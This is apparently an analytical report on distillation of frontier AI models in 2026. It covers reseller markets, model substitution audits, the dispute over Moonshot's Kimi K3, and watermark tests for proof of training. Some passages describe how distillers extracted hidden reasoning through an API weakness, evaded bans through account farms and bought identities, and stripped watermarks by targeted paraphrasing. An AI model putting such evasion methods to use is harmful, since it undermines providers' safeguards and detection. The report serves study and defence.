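Missed campaigns are harder to count than mistaken bans, because wrongly banned users can appeal and reveal the mistake. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that its new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower measure, that the number of reasoning tokens they extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". That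 number would also fall if distillers kept going but collected ordinary answers instead of reasoning traces, or if they had learned to hide. There is still good reason to believe the decline is real, because some of the new restrictions apply to every new API account, including those that Anthropic hasn't identified as suspicious.

A provider could estimate how many distillers' accounts it misses by comparing two independent methods. Suppose payment records identify 1,000 accounts and an analysis of prompts identifies 800, with 400 on both lists. The prompt analysis found 40% of the accounts on the payment list. If it found the same share of all distillers' accounts, there are 2,000 in total. The two methods together found 1,400, so they missed about 600. The number missed would be higher if distillers who hide their payments well also disguise their prompts well, which seems likely. Anthropic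 did not publish such an estimate in February or September.

Another provider's list of suspects could serve as the second method, because several of these companies also used other American models. Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs and cloud companies. In its June letter, it asked Congress to clarify antitrust rules so that American labs could share information about detecting distillation, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm.

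## Resellers, proxy services and account farms

According to Anthropic, the labs it accused of distillation generally reached Claude through resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". A customer sends a request to the reseller's server, which forwards it to the provider through one of the reseller's accounts and passes back the reply. The provider sees the reseller's payment card and network address instead of the customer's. The reseller can also keep a copy of the exchange and sell it to a lab that has never contacted the provider.

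### How the market works

Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reported in the newsletter ChinaTalk that few businesses in this trade do every job themselves. Account farms register accounts in bulk, other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers or payment cards, and transfer stations forward customers' requests. Small shops buy access wholesale and sell it to individuals. When a provider shuts down one transfer station, the station's suppliers and customers remain, and another can open within hours.

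Resellers operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reported that six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sold access to Claude and other models, according to someone who works there.

Qian found that resellers' customers usually pay one yuan, about 14 US cents, for tokens that cost a dollar from Anthropic. Resellers can achieve part of this discount by splitting one flat-rate subscription among several customers or collecting free trial credit, and some use stolen cards. They may also serve a cheaper model under Claude's name. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use low prices mainly to attract customers and make their real profit by selling the customers' stored conversations. Qian calls systematic sales of this kind unverified. The low prices aren't good evidence of them, since a reseller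 using stolen cards could charge almost anything and still make money.

### Collection through someone else's accounts

Sometimes a provider can tell that somebody is collecting its model's replies but not who. The prompts may be repetitive and plainly designed to produce training data, but the account details identify only the reseller.

Alibaba's campaign is the clearest example of several companies sharing a reseller's accounts, since some of the accounts behind it also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. To tell such customers apart, an investigator needs clues in the text the customers wrote, such as the name of an internal project or of a folder on an engineer's computer. A reseller normally forwards this text unchanged because the model needs it to answer.

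### Collection mixed with unrelated traffic

Resellers also serve many people who have no interest in distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic described a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic said this mixing made detection harder. Qian argues that such networks belong to a much larger market, and objects that Anthropic and the White House treated them as tools built for a few labs.

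Qian's objection matters for judging intent because a reseller with a thousand customers mixes their requests simply by doing business. The mixture is therefore not evidence that a lab was trying to hide. Mixing also makes account totals harder to interpret. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts across the three campaigns it reported in February. If that total includes the network's 20,000, most of the accounts may also have carried requests from people who weren't distilling anything.

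Suppose a reseller forwards 300,000 requests a day, of which 30,000 come from a lab distilling the provider's model. A test on all the reseller's traffic would mostly measure ordinary programming work. If the provider banned all the reseller's accounts, 90% of the interrupted requests would have nothing to do with distillation, although their senders may have broken other rules by using the reseller.

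Investigators can sometimes separate the customers who share a reseller's account. In a biosecurity case, Anthropic examined an account that turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic could still isolate one customer's work, a grant application for research on poxviruses that took about an hour to write. Two labs that were both asking for solutions to coding problems would be much harder to separate.

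### Stored transcripts

A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need to send the provider any requests. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through applications or routing services (which direct requests to a choice of models), and these intermediaries had recorded and sold the conversations. Anthropic's logs would contain the same conversations, but they wouldn't look like distillation, because the people who wrote the prompts actually wanted the answers.

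Anthropic did not explain how it learned of the purchases. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, so its engineers may have revealed the source of the data while asking Claude for help. If that is how Anthropic found out, it could have missed a lab that bought the same transcripts but used another company's programming assistant.

Stored transcripts also make the number of exchanges in a provider's logs a less reliable measure of how much training data labs obtain. If a reseller saves two million exchanges and sells the set to five labs, each lab gets two million training examples, or ten million in total, but the provider has logged only two million exchanges, none of them from a lab.

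According to Anthropic, MiniMax went further and set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese ones, not even MiniMax's. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect users' exchanges for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for this, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly and go to resellers for foreign ones. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, though MiniMax might also have hidden it to avoid the embarrassment of selling its rivals' products. Anthropic did not publish its evidence connecting the shell company to MiniMax, or name the company, which would at least have let outsiders check company registers.

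Some transcripts do circulate. Qian found several datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, with no clear indication of who had collected them. Chinese labs also buy training data that American firms built, according to *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026). Those purchases could explain a sudden improvement that an accuser might attribute to distillation.

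### Evidence from Chinese documents

Chinese researchers have described some distillation themselves. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on 17 November, drew on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, and that companies were writing software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

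In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to use one expensive query repeatedly.

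These papers are much better evidence than a provider's logs that replies were used for training, because the researchers publish what they did with them. But the papers describe openly published projects, some of them small, so they provide little evidence about whether the covert campaigns produced commercial models. Researchers can also name their teacher model without disclosing who sold them access to it.

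### Audits of unofficial APIs

Researchers who buy access from a reseller may also be wrong about which model they used. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched the code that researchers publish with their papers for the addresses of unofficial APIs. They found 17 such services in the code for 187 papers, most of them by authors in places such as China where some providers restrict access. They then tested three popular services between September and December 2025. (Qian's article says they audited all 17.)

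The researchers tested eight models on each of three services, for 24 combinations. They sent each one questions chosen to bring out differences between models and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. When the researchers ran the same test on services they had built themselves, it wrongly flagged services that supplied the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

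The real rate may be higher. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger model than the customer had ordered, and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply one. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers that most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight Chinese model, yet its score on a difficult mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points. A model that small should have done far worse. The mismatches are decent evidence that many of the services behaved differently from the official ones, but weaker evidence about which model replaced which.

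A service can also pass this test but give poor answers. Gemini-2.5-flash looked genuine on all three services, but it scored about 37% on medical exam questions, compared with 84% through Google's official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra using questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often miss. Seven of the ten low-priced resellers gave significantly less accurate answers than the official service for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The worst reseller answered 41% of the Claude questions correctly, compared with 100% for Anthropic's API. With so few resellers, the difference between the price groups could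 be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Occasional substitution is harder to detect. When Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a more deliberate deception, in which a seller recognises tests and supplies the genuine model only for them.

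Neither audit gives a rate for the transfer stations that labs use. Wu and colleagues chose services with English-language websites that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. They also could not tell whether a reseller had substituted a model or changed its instructions.

### Effects on training data and later accusations

A lab that pays a reseller for Claude's answers may therefore end up training on another model's. Suppose it buys 100,000 coding solutions, but 30,000 come from a cheaper model. Claude solves 80% of the problems and the cheaper model 40%. The lab runs every solution and discards the failures, leaving 56,000 of Claude's and 12,000 of the other model's. It has 15% fewer usable solutions than if all had come from Claude, and about 18% of them came from a model it didn't choose. That loss is tolerable, but the damage would be worse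 with essays or the grading of answers, where no program can easily remove the bad examples.

Resellers may also add their own instructions, which can change the model's answers. For one question that used 36 input tokens through OpenAI's API, three of the resellers in Wu and colleagues' study reported over 4,400. Either hidden instructions or false token counts would explain the difference.

Substitution can cause mistakes in both directions when somebody later tests a model for distillation. If most of the "Claude" transcripts really came from Qwen, a test might find no trace of Claude even though the lab had tried to distil it. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests for its Kimi model to Claude. If so, a test could correctly detect Claude's influence in the model of a developer who trained on those replies, and the developer could truthfully deny having tried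 to use Claude.

Requests that a reseller diverts to another model never reach the provider, so they don't appear in its logs. But if a reseller adds the same hidden instructions to every request, its customers will appear to share a distinctive prompt, which is one of the clues investigators use to link accounts. An investigator who didn't recognise the added text could mistake unrelated customers for one campaign. The three resellers all reported exactly 4,224 cached tokens (input the provider had already processed) on the same question, perhaps because they used the same wholesaler or software.

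### Identity checks

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. It can require this check when it suspects unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It had already tightened verification for educational, security-research and startup accounts, which fraudsters exploited most often.

These checks establish who opened an account, but not who uses it afterwards. Qian reports that brokers can recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, and cites an earlier black market in iris scans for the identity project Worldcoin, where a scan sold for less than $30. At $30 each, verified identities for the roughly 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba would have cost about $750,000, which a large company could easily afford. That is about 2.6 cents for each of the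 28.8 million exchanges.

The cost rises quickly if the provider also bans accounts sooner. If Anthropic had banned every account within two hours, Alibaba would have had to replace 42,000 accounts a day at its peak. Buying an identity for each one would cost up to $1.26 million a day. Identity checks are therefore much more useful alongside fast detection than on their own. They still require honest customers to hand over sensitive documents, and they put the people whose faces the brokers sell at risk, because criminals can reuse those identities for fraud.

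### Cloud and routing partners

Resellers spread their accounts across Anthropic's own API and the cloud companies that offer Claude, so a provider that checks only its direct customers will miss some of those accounts. Its cloud partners would also have to check who their customers are, and require any reseller further down the chain to do the same.

Some partners promise not to keep customers' requests. In another biosecurity case, Anthropic found a platform that used a service with this promise to give dozens of researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that forwarded the requests. The operator returned within days, and the researchers continued to use Claude through partners that kept no records.

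Ending these promises altogether would drive away honest customers, such as hospitals and law firms, that have good reasons for wanting them. A provider could instead offer them only to organisations it had verified, but a verified company could still quietly sell copies of its users' conversations, as SenseTime's suppliers apparently did.

### Sharing indicators

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI labs, cloud companies and authorities. There is a strong case for this because resellers often sell access to several companies' models. If Anthropic identifies a network address or payment card that a reseller also uses with OpenAI, OpenAI can start its investigation from that lead.

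A mistake can spread the same way. A startup that Anthropic wrongly flags might lose access to every leading model within a week and never learn which company made the error. Sharing can also make evidence look stronger than it is. If OpenAI suspects an account only because it was on Anthropic's list, its suspicion isn't independent confirmation. To keep their evidence independent, each provider would have to record its own findings before seeing the other's list.

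### Whether enforcement can keep up

Uren argued in Lawfare, an American law and national security publication, that resellers would adapt to anything short of an outright ban. Ordinary customers finance much of the market, so transcripts would keep accumulating even if labs stopped paying for access. He also doubted that the US government would risk its relations with China, since it had recently held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies to the Entity List. Banned operators returned quickly, which supports his view of the market.

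*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026) argues the opposite, that Washington "has the tools to go after" the resellers. The best reply to Uren is that enforcement can reduce distillation without closing the market. A student who loses access can wait for another transfer station to open, but a lab collecting millions of exchanges a day needs a steady supply, and repeated bans make that expensive. The labs are also few, large and easy to find. Uren thought action against named companies looked more promising, and Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Three weeks later, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, which weakens his earlier doubt about its political will.

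This reply is convincing for labs that send huge numbers of requests through resellers, because the provider has a chance of identifying them. It is less convincing for labs that buy stored transcripts. To penalise such a lab, a government would need evidence of the sale, such as a payment record or a former employee's testimony, and both the buyer and the seller may be in China.

The Chinese authorities could investigate such sales more easily. Qian says that most transfer stations are technically illegal in China because they lack the required registration, but that the government has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models. According to AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials raised the collection of American models' outputs with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were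 open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

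## The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3

In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot then released K3's weights, so outsiders could examine the model itself. OpenAI and a group of independent researchers later added their own evidence. Of all these disputes, this one should give investigators the best chance of tying account records to a named model.

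### The charge and the replies

A Moonshot employee said K3 launched on 15 July. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* gave the date as 17 July and reported that heavy demand forced the company to stop taking new subscriptions three days later. Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 27 July. In its announcement, which CyberScoop quoted, the company conceded that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

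On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build K3, according to Digital Journal's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026). *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that Kratsios alleged large-scale distillation of Fable 5. He was claiming that Moonshot had used the model's outputs in training, which went further than most of what providers had alleged from their logs. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called it "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

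Several AI researchers objected the next day. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that they called the accusations "political" and "reckless", complained that officials had shown no evidence, and argued that copyright does not cover a model's output. The complaint about evidence was fair. The copyright argument, even if correct, bears only on whether distillation would have been theft, not on whether Moonshot did it. Others pointed to K3's technical innovations, but a developer can design a new kind of model and still fine-tune it on a rival's replies.

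Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop before publication. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically on X that, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, the company must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS".

### What a developer can do in fifteen days

Xian's argument counts against the idea that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's outputs from the start. Pretraining a model of this size takes far longer than two weeks, so K3 must have gained most of its knowledge before Fable 5 went on general sale.

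But developers mostly use distilled data in fine-tuning, which takes much less time. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. If Moonshot kept up that rate for the first eight days of July and sent a fifth of the requests to Fable 5, it would have had 400,000 replies by 8 July, and another week to filter them, fine-tune K3 and test the result. DeepSeek used only a few thousand worked solutions in the first fine-tuning stage of R1. Two weeks is tight, but long enough to add useful data to a nearly finished model.

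Xian may also have assumed too late a date for when people began using Fable 5. Anthropic apologised in June for secretly limiting how much the model would help with AI research, which suggests that some people were using it before July.

Moonshot may also have used Fable 5 for benchmarking. Its announcement said that K3 trailed Fable 5, a comparison that required Fable 5's test results. Moonshot could have taken these from Anthropic's publications or run the tests itself. If it ran them, Anthropic's logs would contain Moonshot's benchmarking requests from the two weeks in question. An investigator who knew only that Moonshot had used Fable 5 before the launch could easily mistake those requests for distillation.

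### What outside researchers found in K3

In August eight researchers released *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026), which became known as "Stolen Thoughts". They had recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models through an API weakness that the companies then closed. In an appendix they used some of these traces to look for signs of distillation in open-weight models, including K3.

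Their main experiment tested whether a few words of Claude's reasoning would make K3 write like Claude. They took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many subjects, and started K3's reasoning on each with the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning. On several questions this was only a few words, such as "This is a known". K3 then wrote the rest of its reasoning and its entire answer, and they measured how many sequences of up to three words that answer shared with the beginning of Opus's answer.

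With the borrowed opening, K3 began its answer to one physics question with the heading "Setting Up the Problem" and a sentence almost identical to Opus's. Without it, K3 used no heading and began differently. K3's overlap with Opus increased on 29 of the 30 questions. The researchers ran the same experiment on another open-weight model, Inkling, and had K3 and Inkling borrow openings from each other. In the table, a score of 1 would mean complete overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the opening.

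| Model tested | Source of the opening | Questions | Overlap without the opening | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | Opus 4.8 | science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| K3 | Opus 4.8 | other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| K3 | Inkling | science and mathematics | 0.337 | 0.359 |
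| K3 | Inkling | other subjects | 0.263 | 0.272 |

Only K3's response to Opus was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making several comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation for it. But the scores exaggerate how much K3 normally sounds like Opus, because the researchers generated up to 100 answers at a time and scored the one closest to Opus's.

K3's reasoning shifted towards Opus's much less than its answers did. On 90 mathematics and programming problems, Panfilov and colleagues gave K3 the first four words of Opus's reasoning and trained a classifier to tell the two models' reasoning apart. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the classifier scored 0.99 on K3's ordinary reasoning and 0.97 when K3 was given Opus's opening words, so the two were still easy to distinguish. Four words from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered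 the score to 0.96, so the shift did not depend on Opus's own words.

GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, moved further, from 0.99 to 0.94. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling did not move towards Opus. A single word had a noticeable effect on both K3 and GLM-5.2. K3 changed little more when it received up to 16 words, while GLM-5.2 levelled off after eight. This pattern is the best reason to take the experiment seriously. The words seem more likely to have cued habits the models had already learned in training than to have given them a sample to imitate, since a longer sample should have kept helping them imitate it.

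The researchers also checked whether K3 had memorised Opus's reasoning word for word. Let p be the probability that K3 reproduces the next 16 tokens exactly. The probability that it does so at least once in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model gave each correct token a 75% chance, p would be 0.75¹⁶, or about 0.01, and the passage would appear about once in 100 attempts. K3 would need about ten billion attempts to reproduce a passage of Opus's reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues concluded that none of the models they tested had memorised the traces in any practical sense.

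K3 was much better at reproducing the visible answers. Given Opus's complete reasoning for a question, it needed about 100,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's answer, while Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash needed more than 100 trillion. On ten problems from a 2025 American mathematics contest, K3, given only its own reasoning, needed about 100 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of the answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. No other model did so within 100 million attempts.

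K3's unaided reasoning also resembled GPT-5.6 Sol's more than Opus's. The researchers listed the 40 most distinctive words and phrases in each model's reasoning. K3 shared 12 with Sol, but it shared none with Opus until it received an opening from Opus. The shared vocabulary was mostly hedging, such as "perhaps" and "likely", which is weak evidence by itself. Still, this paper alone gives at least as much reason to suspect that K3 was distilled from OpenAI's models as from Anthropic's.

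### How strong the findings are

Panfilov and colleagues warn that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". One of them, Joachim Schaeffer, told The Stack that "there's no proof", but that their observations were consistent with distillation (The Stack's *Might Chinese labs have uncovered this reasoning-block decryption method first?*).

K3 could have picked up these habits in several ways. Datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning have circulated on Hugging Face with no clear origin, and anyone could have trained on them. K3 could have learned from earlier Kimi models that had themselves learned from Claude. Its resemblance to Sol might come from OpenAI's open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible to anyone who runs them. Anthropic also says that Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the replies for training. Training on those replies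 would be distillation, but a developer could do it without obtaining Claude's hidden reasoning.

K3 may also be better than the other models at recognising and continuing a style. It did not respond to Inkling's openings, which counts against this, but its answers already overlapped more with Inkling's than with Opus's, so the overlap may have had less room to increase. The researchers also had to run the models through different hosting companies, whose settings they could not control, and they could not collect more traces before the companies fixed the weakness.

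The results are decent evidence that K3 learned from text written by Claude and GPT models, but much weaker evidence about who collected that text or how. They don't directly test Kratsios's accusation, because none of the comparisons used Fable 5. Two Claude models probably write alike in some ways, so K3 might respond to Opus's words because it was trained on either Opus's text or Fable's, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

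### Fable 5 or Opus

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge about Fable 5. They wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. But Anthropic's published account of Moonshot mostly concerns Claude Opus, and its February post can't confirm the charge because Anthropic wrote it before releasing Fable 5. The post describes a later phase of Moonshot's campaign in which the company tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, so Moonshot's alleged interest in reasoning traces goes back well before K3.

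The two accounts can both be true if Fable 5 supplied a small share of a large total. If 2% of the 23 million exchanges in Anthropic's count were with Fable 5, Moonshot would have sent nearly all of its traffic to other models but still collected 460,000 replies from Fable 5, which an official could reasonably call significant. A small share is likely because Anthropic's count covers three months, and Fable 5 was on general sale for only the last of them. Only about half of that month came before K3's launch.

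Alternatively, the agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic did not publish, or evidence from another source, such as a cloud company that sells access to Claude. Their list of the models that Moonshot distilled includes only one version of Opus, the older 4.1. It omits Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models whose traces Panfilov and colleagues used. Either the list is incomplete or the agencies used quite different records.

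The first explanation is the simplest, but it supports a weaker accusation than the one Kratsios made. If Moonshot added a limited amount of Fable 5 data in the last two weeks of K3's development, the data may have improved K3, perhaps on particular tasks, but most of K3's abilities would have come from earlier work. Some of that work may have relied on Opus or GPT, in which case Kratsios could be broadly right about distillation but wrong about the main teacher model.

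### OpenAI's disclosure

On 30 September OpenAI described a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from its models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dated the first activity OpenAI had seen to the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that activity started at a low level on 1 July and increased until 24 and 25 July, when 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the same pattern. OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it said it had "fully disrupted" the operation.

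OpenAI said that individuals working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of this activity, but that it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. It did not say how many of the 16,000 requests came from the core cluster. Johnson noted that OpenAI offered no technical evidence for the attribution and told him it would share nothing more "for security reasons".

Other people knew about similar weaknesses. Panfilov and colleagues say another researcher had reported a related flaw to the providers in May, and their own tests on OpenAI's models took place in early July, when OpenAI first noticed the activity. Some of the earliest requests could therefore have come from researchers. Research would not explain the 4,000 users three weeks later, who look much more like part of an organised operation, but the possibility is a reason not to attribute every request to Moonshot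 because of its form.

The 16,000 requests at the peak also cannot have helped to train the K3 model that Moonshot's customers were already using, because the peak came at least a week after the launch. The weights were due on 27 July, two days after the peak. To include the new data, Moonshot would have had to retrain K3 over a weekend and release a different model from the one it was selling, which is hard to believe. Requests from the first two weeks of July could have contributed to K3, but OpenAI described that activity as low-level and gave no number for it.

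The amount of data was also modest. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning had a median length of about 1,700 tokens on the problems that Panfilov and colleagues used. If each of the 16,000 requests had produced a trace of that length, the total would be about 27 million tokens, or 0.4% of Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning set. That could still be enough for a small set of worked examples like the one DeepSeek used at the start of R1's fine-tuning. Moonshot has since released K3.1 Pro, and data from late July could have gone into that model or a later one.

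OpenAI worded its claim about training carefully, writing that the activity was "consistent with adversarial distillation". The accusation grew stronger in news coverage, as the one against DeepSeek had when other people repeated it. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation to improve Moonshot's own models.

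OpenAI's disclosure makes one part of the case against Moonshot more believable. Anthropic had said in February that Moonshot was trying to obtain Claude's reasoning traces, and OpenAI then reported much the same behaviour on its own service. But the two companies share information about distillation, so OpenAI may have had Anthropic's suspicions in mind when it investigated. OpenAI's logs also could not confirm that Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5.

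### Using the launch date as a control

K3's launch date could help settle the question. Replies that Moonshot's accounts received after K3 was finished cannot have trained it, so they provide a baseline for judging the earlier ones.

Anthropic could take 500 replies that Fable 5 sent to those accounts between 1 and 8 July and match them by subject and length with 500 sent between 20 and 27 July. An examiner would then measure how well K3 predicts each reply and subtract an earlier Kimi model's score, as Rawat and colleagues do. If Moonshot trained K3 on the earlier replies, K3 should predict them better than the later ones. Web text and public datasets could not easily explain the difference, because both groups would come from the same model, accounts and month.

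OpenAI could do the same with the traces it believes the core cluster obtained, using those from the peak on 24 and 25 July as the comparison, but it would struggle to find enough early traces.

Neither company would need Moonshot's cooperation, because K3's weights are public. The test would fail to detect distillation if Moonshot had collected the replies but never used them in K3, had rewritten them heavily first, or had used Fable 5 only to grade K3's own answers. But a clear difference would link particular exchanges in a provider's logs to a particular released model, which nobody has publicly done for K3. For anyone outside Anthropic to check the result, Anthropic would have to share the 1,000 replies and show when and to whom it sent them.

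## Watermarks and planted outputs as proof of training

The researchers who compared K3 with Claude looked for habits that K3 might have picked up by accident, but nobody knows how many models that weren't trained on Claude's replies share those habits. A provider can avoid this problem by planting a signal in its replies based on a secret random key. A model that wasn't trained on the replies could match the signal only by chance, so an examiner can calculate the false positive rate in advance, which isn't possible with any other kind of model evidence.

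### A green-list watermark, step by step

A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities and drawing the next token at random. With a green-list watermark, the provider's software does two things before each draw. It uses the secret key and the last few tokens to pick a share γ of the vocabulary, called the green list, and then adds a bonus δ to the green tokens' scores. Because the list changes with the preceding tokens, the text doesn't favour a fixed set of words that a reader could notice.

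The bonus multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ. If δ is 1 and the green tokens start with 25% of the probability, the bonus raises their share to about 48%. When one token outside the green list is clearly right, as after "2 + 2 =", the green tokens might start with 0.1% and rise to only 0.3%. The watermark therefore builds up mainly in text that could be worded in many ways and has little effect on sums or names.

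Anyone with the key can rebuild each green list and count the green tokens. If T is the number of tokens scored and G the number that are green, an unmarked text should have about γT green tokens, and

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

measures how far the count exceeds that, in standard deviations.

If γ is 0.25 and 26.5% of a suspected student's tokens are green, a sample of 10,000 tokens contains 2,650 green tokens where chance predicts 2,500, and z is about 3.5. About one in 3,800 unmarked texts would score that high. Over 100,000 tokens, the same 26.5% gives a z of about 11, which chance would practically never produce. Students pick up only a weakened form of their teacher's watermark, but an examiner can compensate by scoring more text.

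The formula assumes that every scored token is an independent draw, and repeated text breaks that assumption. Suppose a model that never trained on watermarked text ends 200 of its answers with the same stock phrase, whose last token happens to be green. Chance predicts 50 green tokens in those 200 places, but the examiner counts 200. If the other 9,800 tokens are green at the rate chance predicts, the total is again 2,650 and z is again 3.5. Examiners therefore count each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once. They also skip combinations that appeared in the prompt, because a model can copy watermarked text from its prompt without having trained on any.

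### Radioactivity

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) showed that a language model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a trace of the watermark. The term for this effect, radioactivity, comes from earlier work on images.

In one experiment, researchers had Llama-2-chat-7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, using a watermark with γ = 0.25. They mixed this text with unwatermarked text from the same model in several proportions and fine-tuned an older Llama model on each mixture. The watermarked text did not make the fine-tuned models noticeably worse on standard tests.

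The smallest detectable share depended on whether the examiner had the student's weights and whether the provider had kept the exact replies the student trained on. With the weights, an examiner can feed the student text the teacher wrote and check at each position whether the student's preferred next token is green. Without them, the examiner has to collect the student's own answers, which took roughly 10,000 queries. The table gives the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance.

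| Examiner's access | Provider kept the replies used in training | Provider did not |
|---|---|---|
| Student's weights | below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Student's text only | below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | below 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked |

Good log evidence therefore makes this test far more sensitive. If the provider can narrow its logs to a set of replies and the student used one in twenty of them, the p-value in the experiment with 5% marked data and open weights falls to about 10⁻¹⁶. A provider that can't tell a distiller's accounts from everyone else's can still run the test using new watermarked text on similar subjects.

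The experiment also showed that repeated text can cause false positives. Sander and colleagues tested a student model that had not been trained on watermarked text. Without the stricter rules on repetition, the average p-value from its text alone was below 10⁻³⁰, and a careless examiner would have concluded with near-total certainty that it had been trained on such text. With the rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for a model with no such training.

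Detection also depends heavily on how many preceding tokens the watermark uses to determine the green list. With one token, the p-value from the student's text was about 10⁻⁴⁴. With two it was 10⁻¹⁰, and with four it was about 0.04, because longer combinations seldom recur in the training data, so the student has little chance to learn them. Further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the trace, raising the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, but did not erase it.

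### Rewriting the replies before training

A distiller who suspects a watermark can rewrite the replies before using them. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, studied two ways of doing this. In the untargeted method, another model paraphrases every reply. In the targeted method, the distiller first uses the collected replies to estimate which tokens the watermark favours after each short run of tokens. The paraphrasing model then subtracts a penalty from those tokens' scores, which works like the same watermark in reverse.

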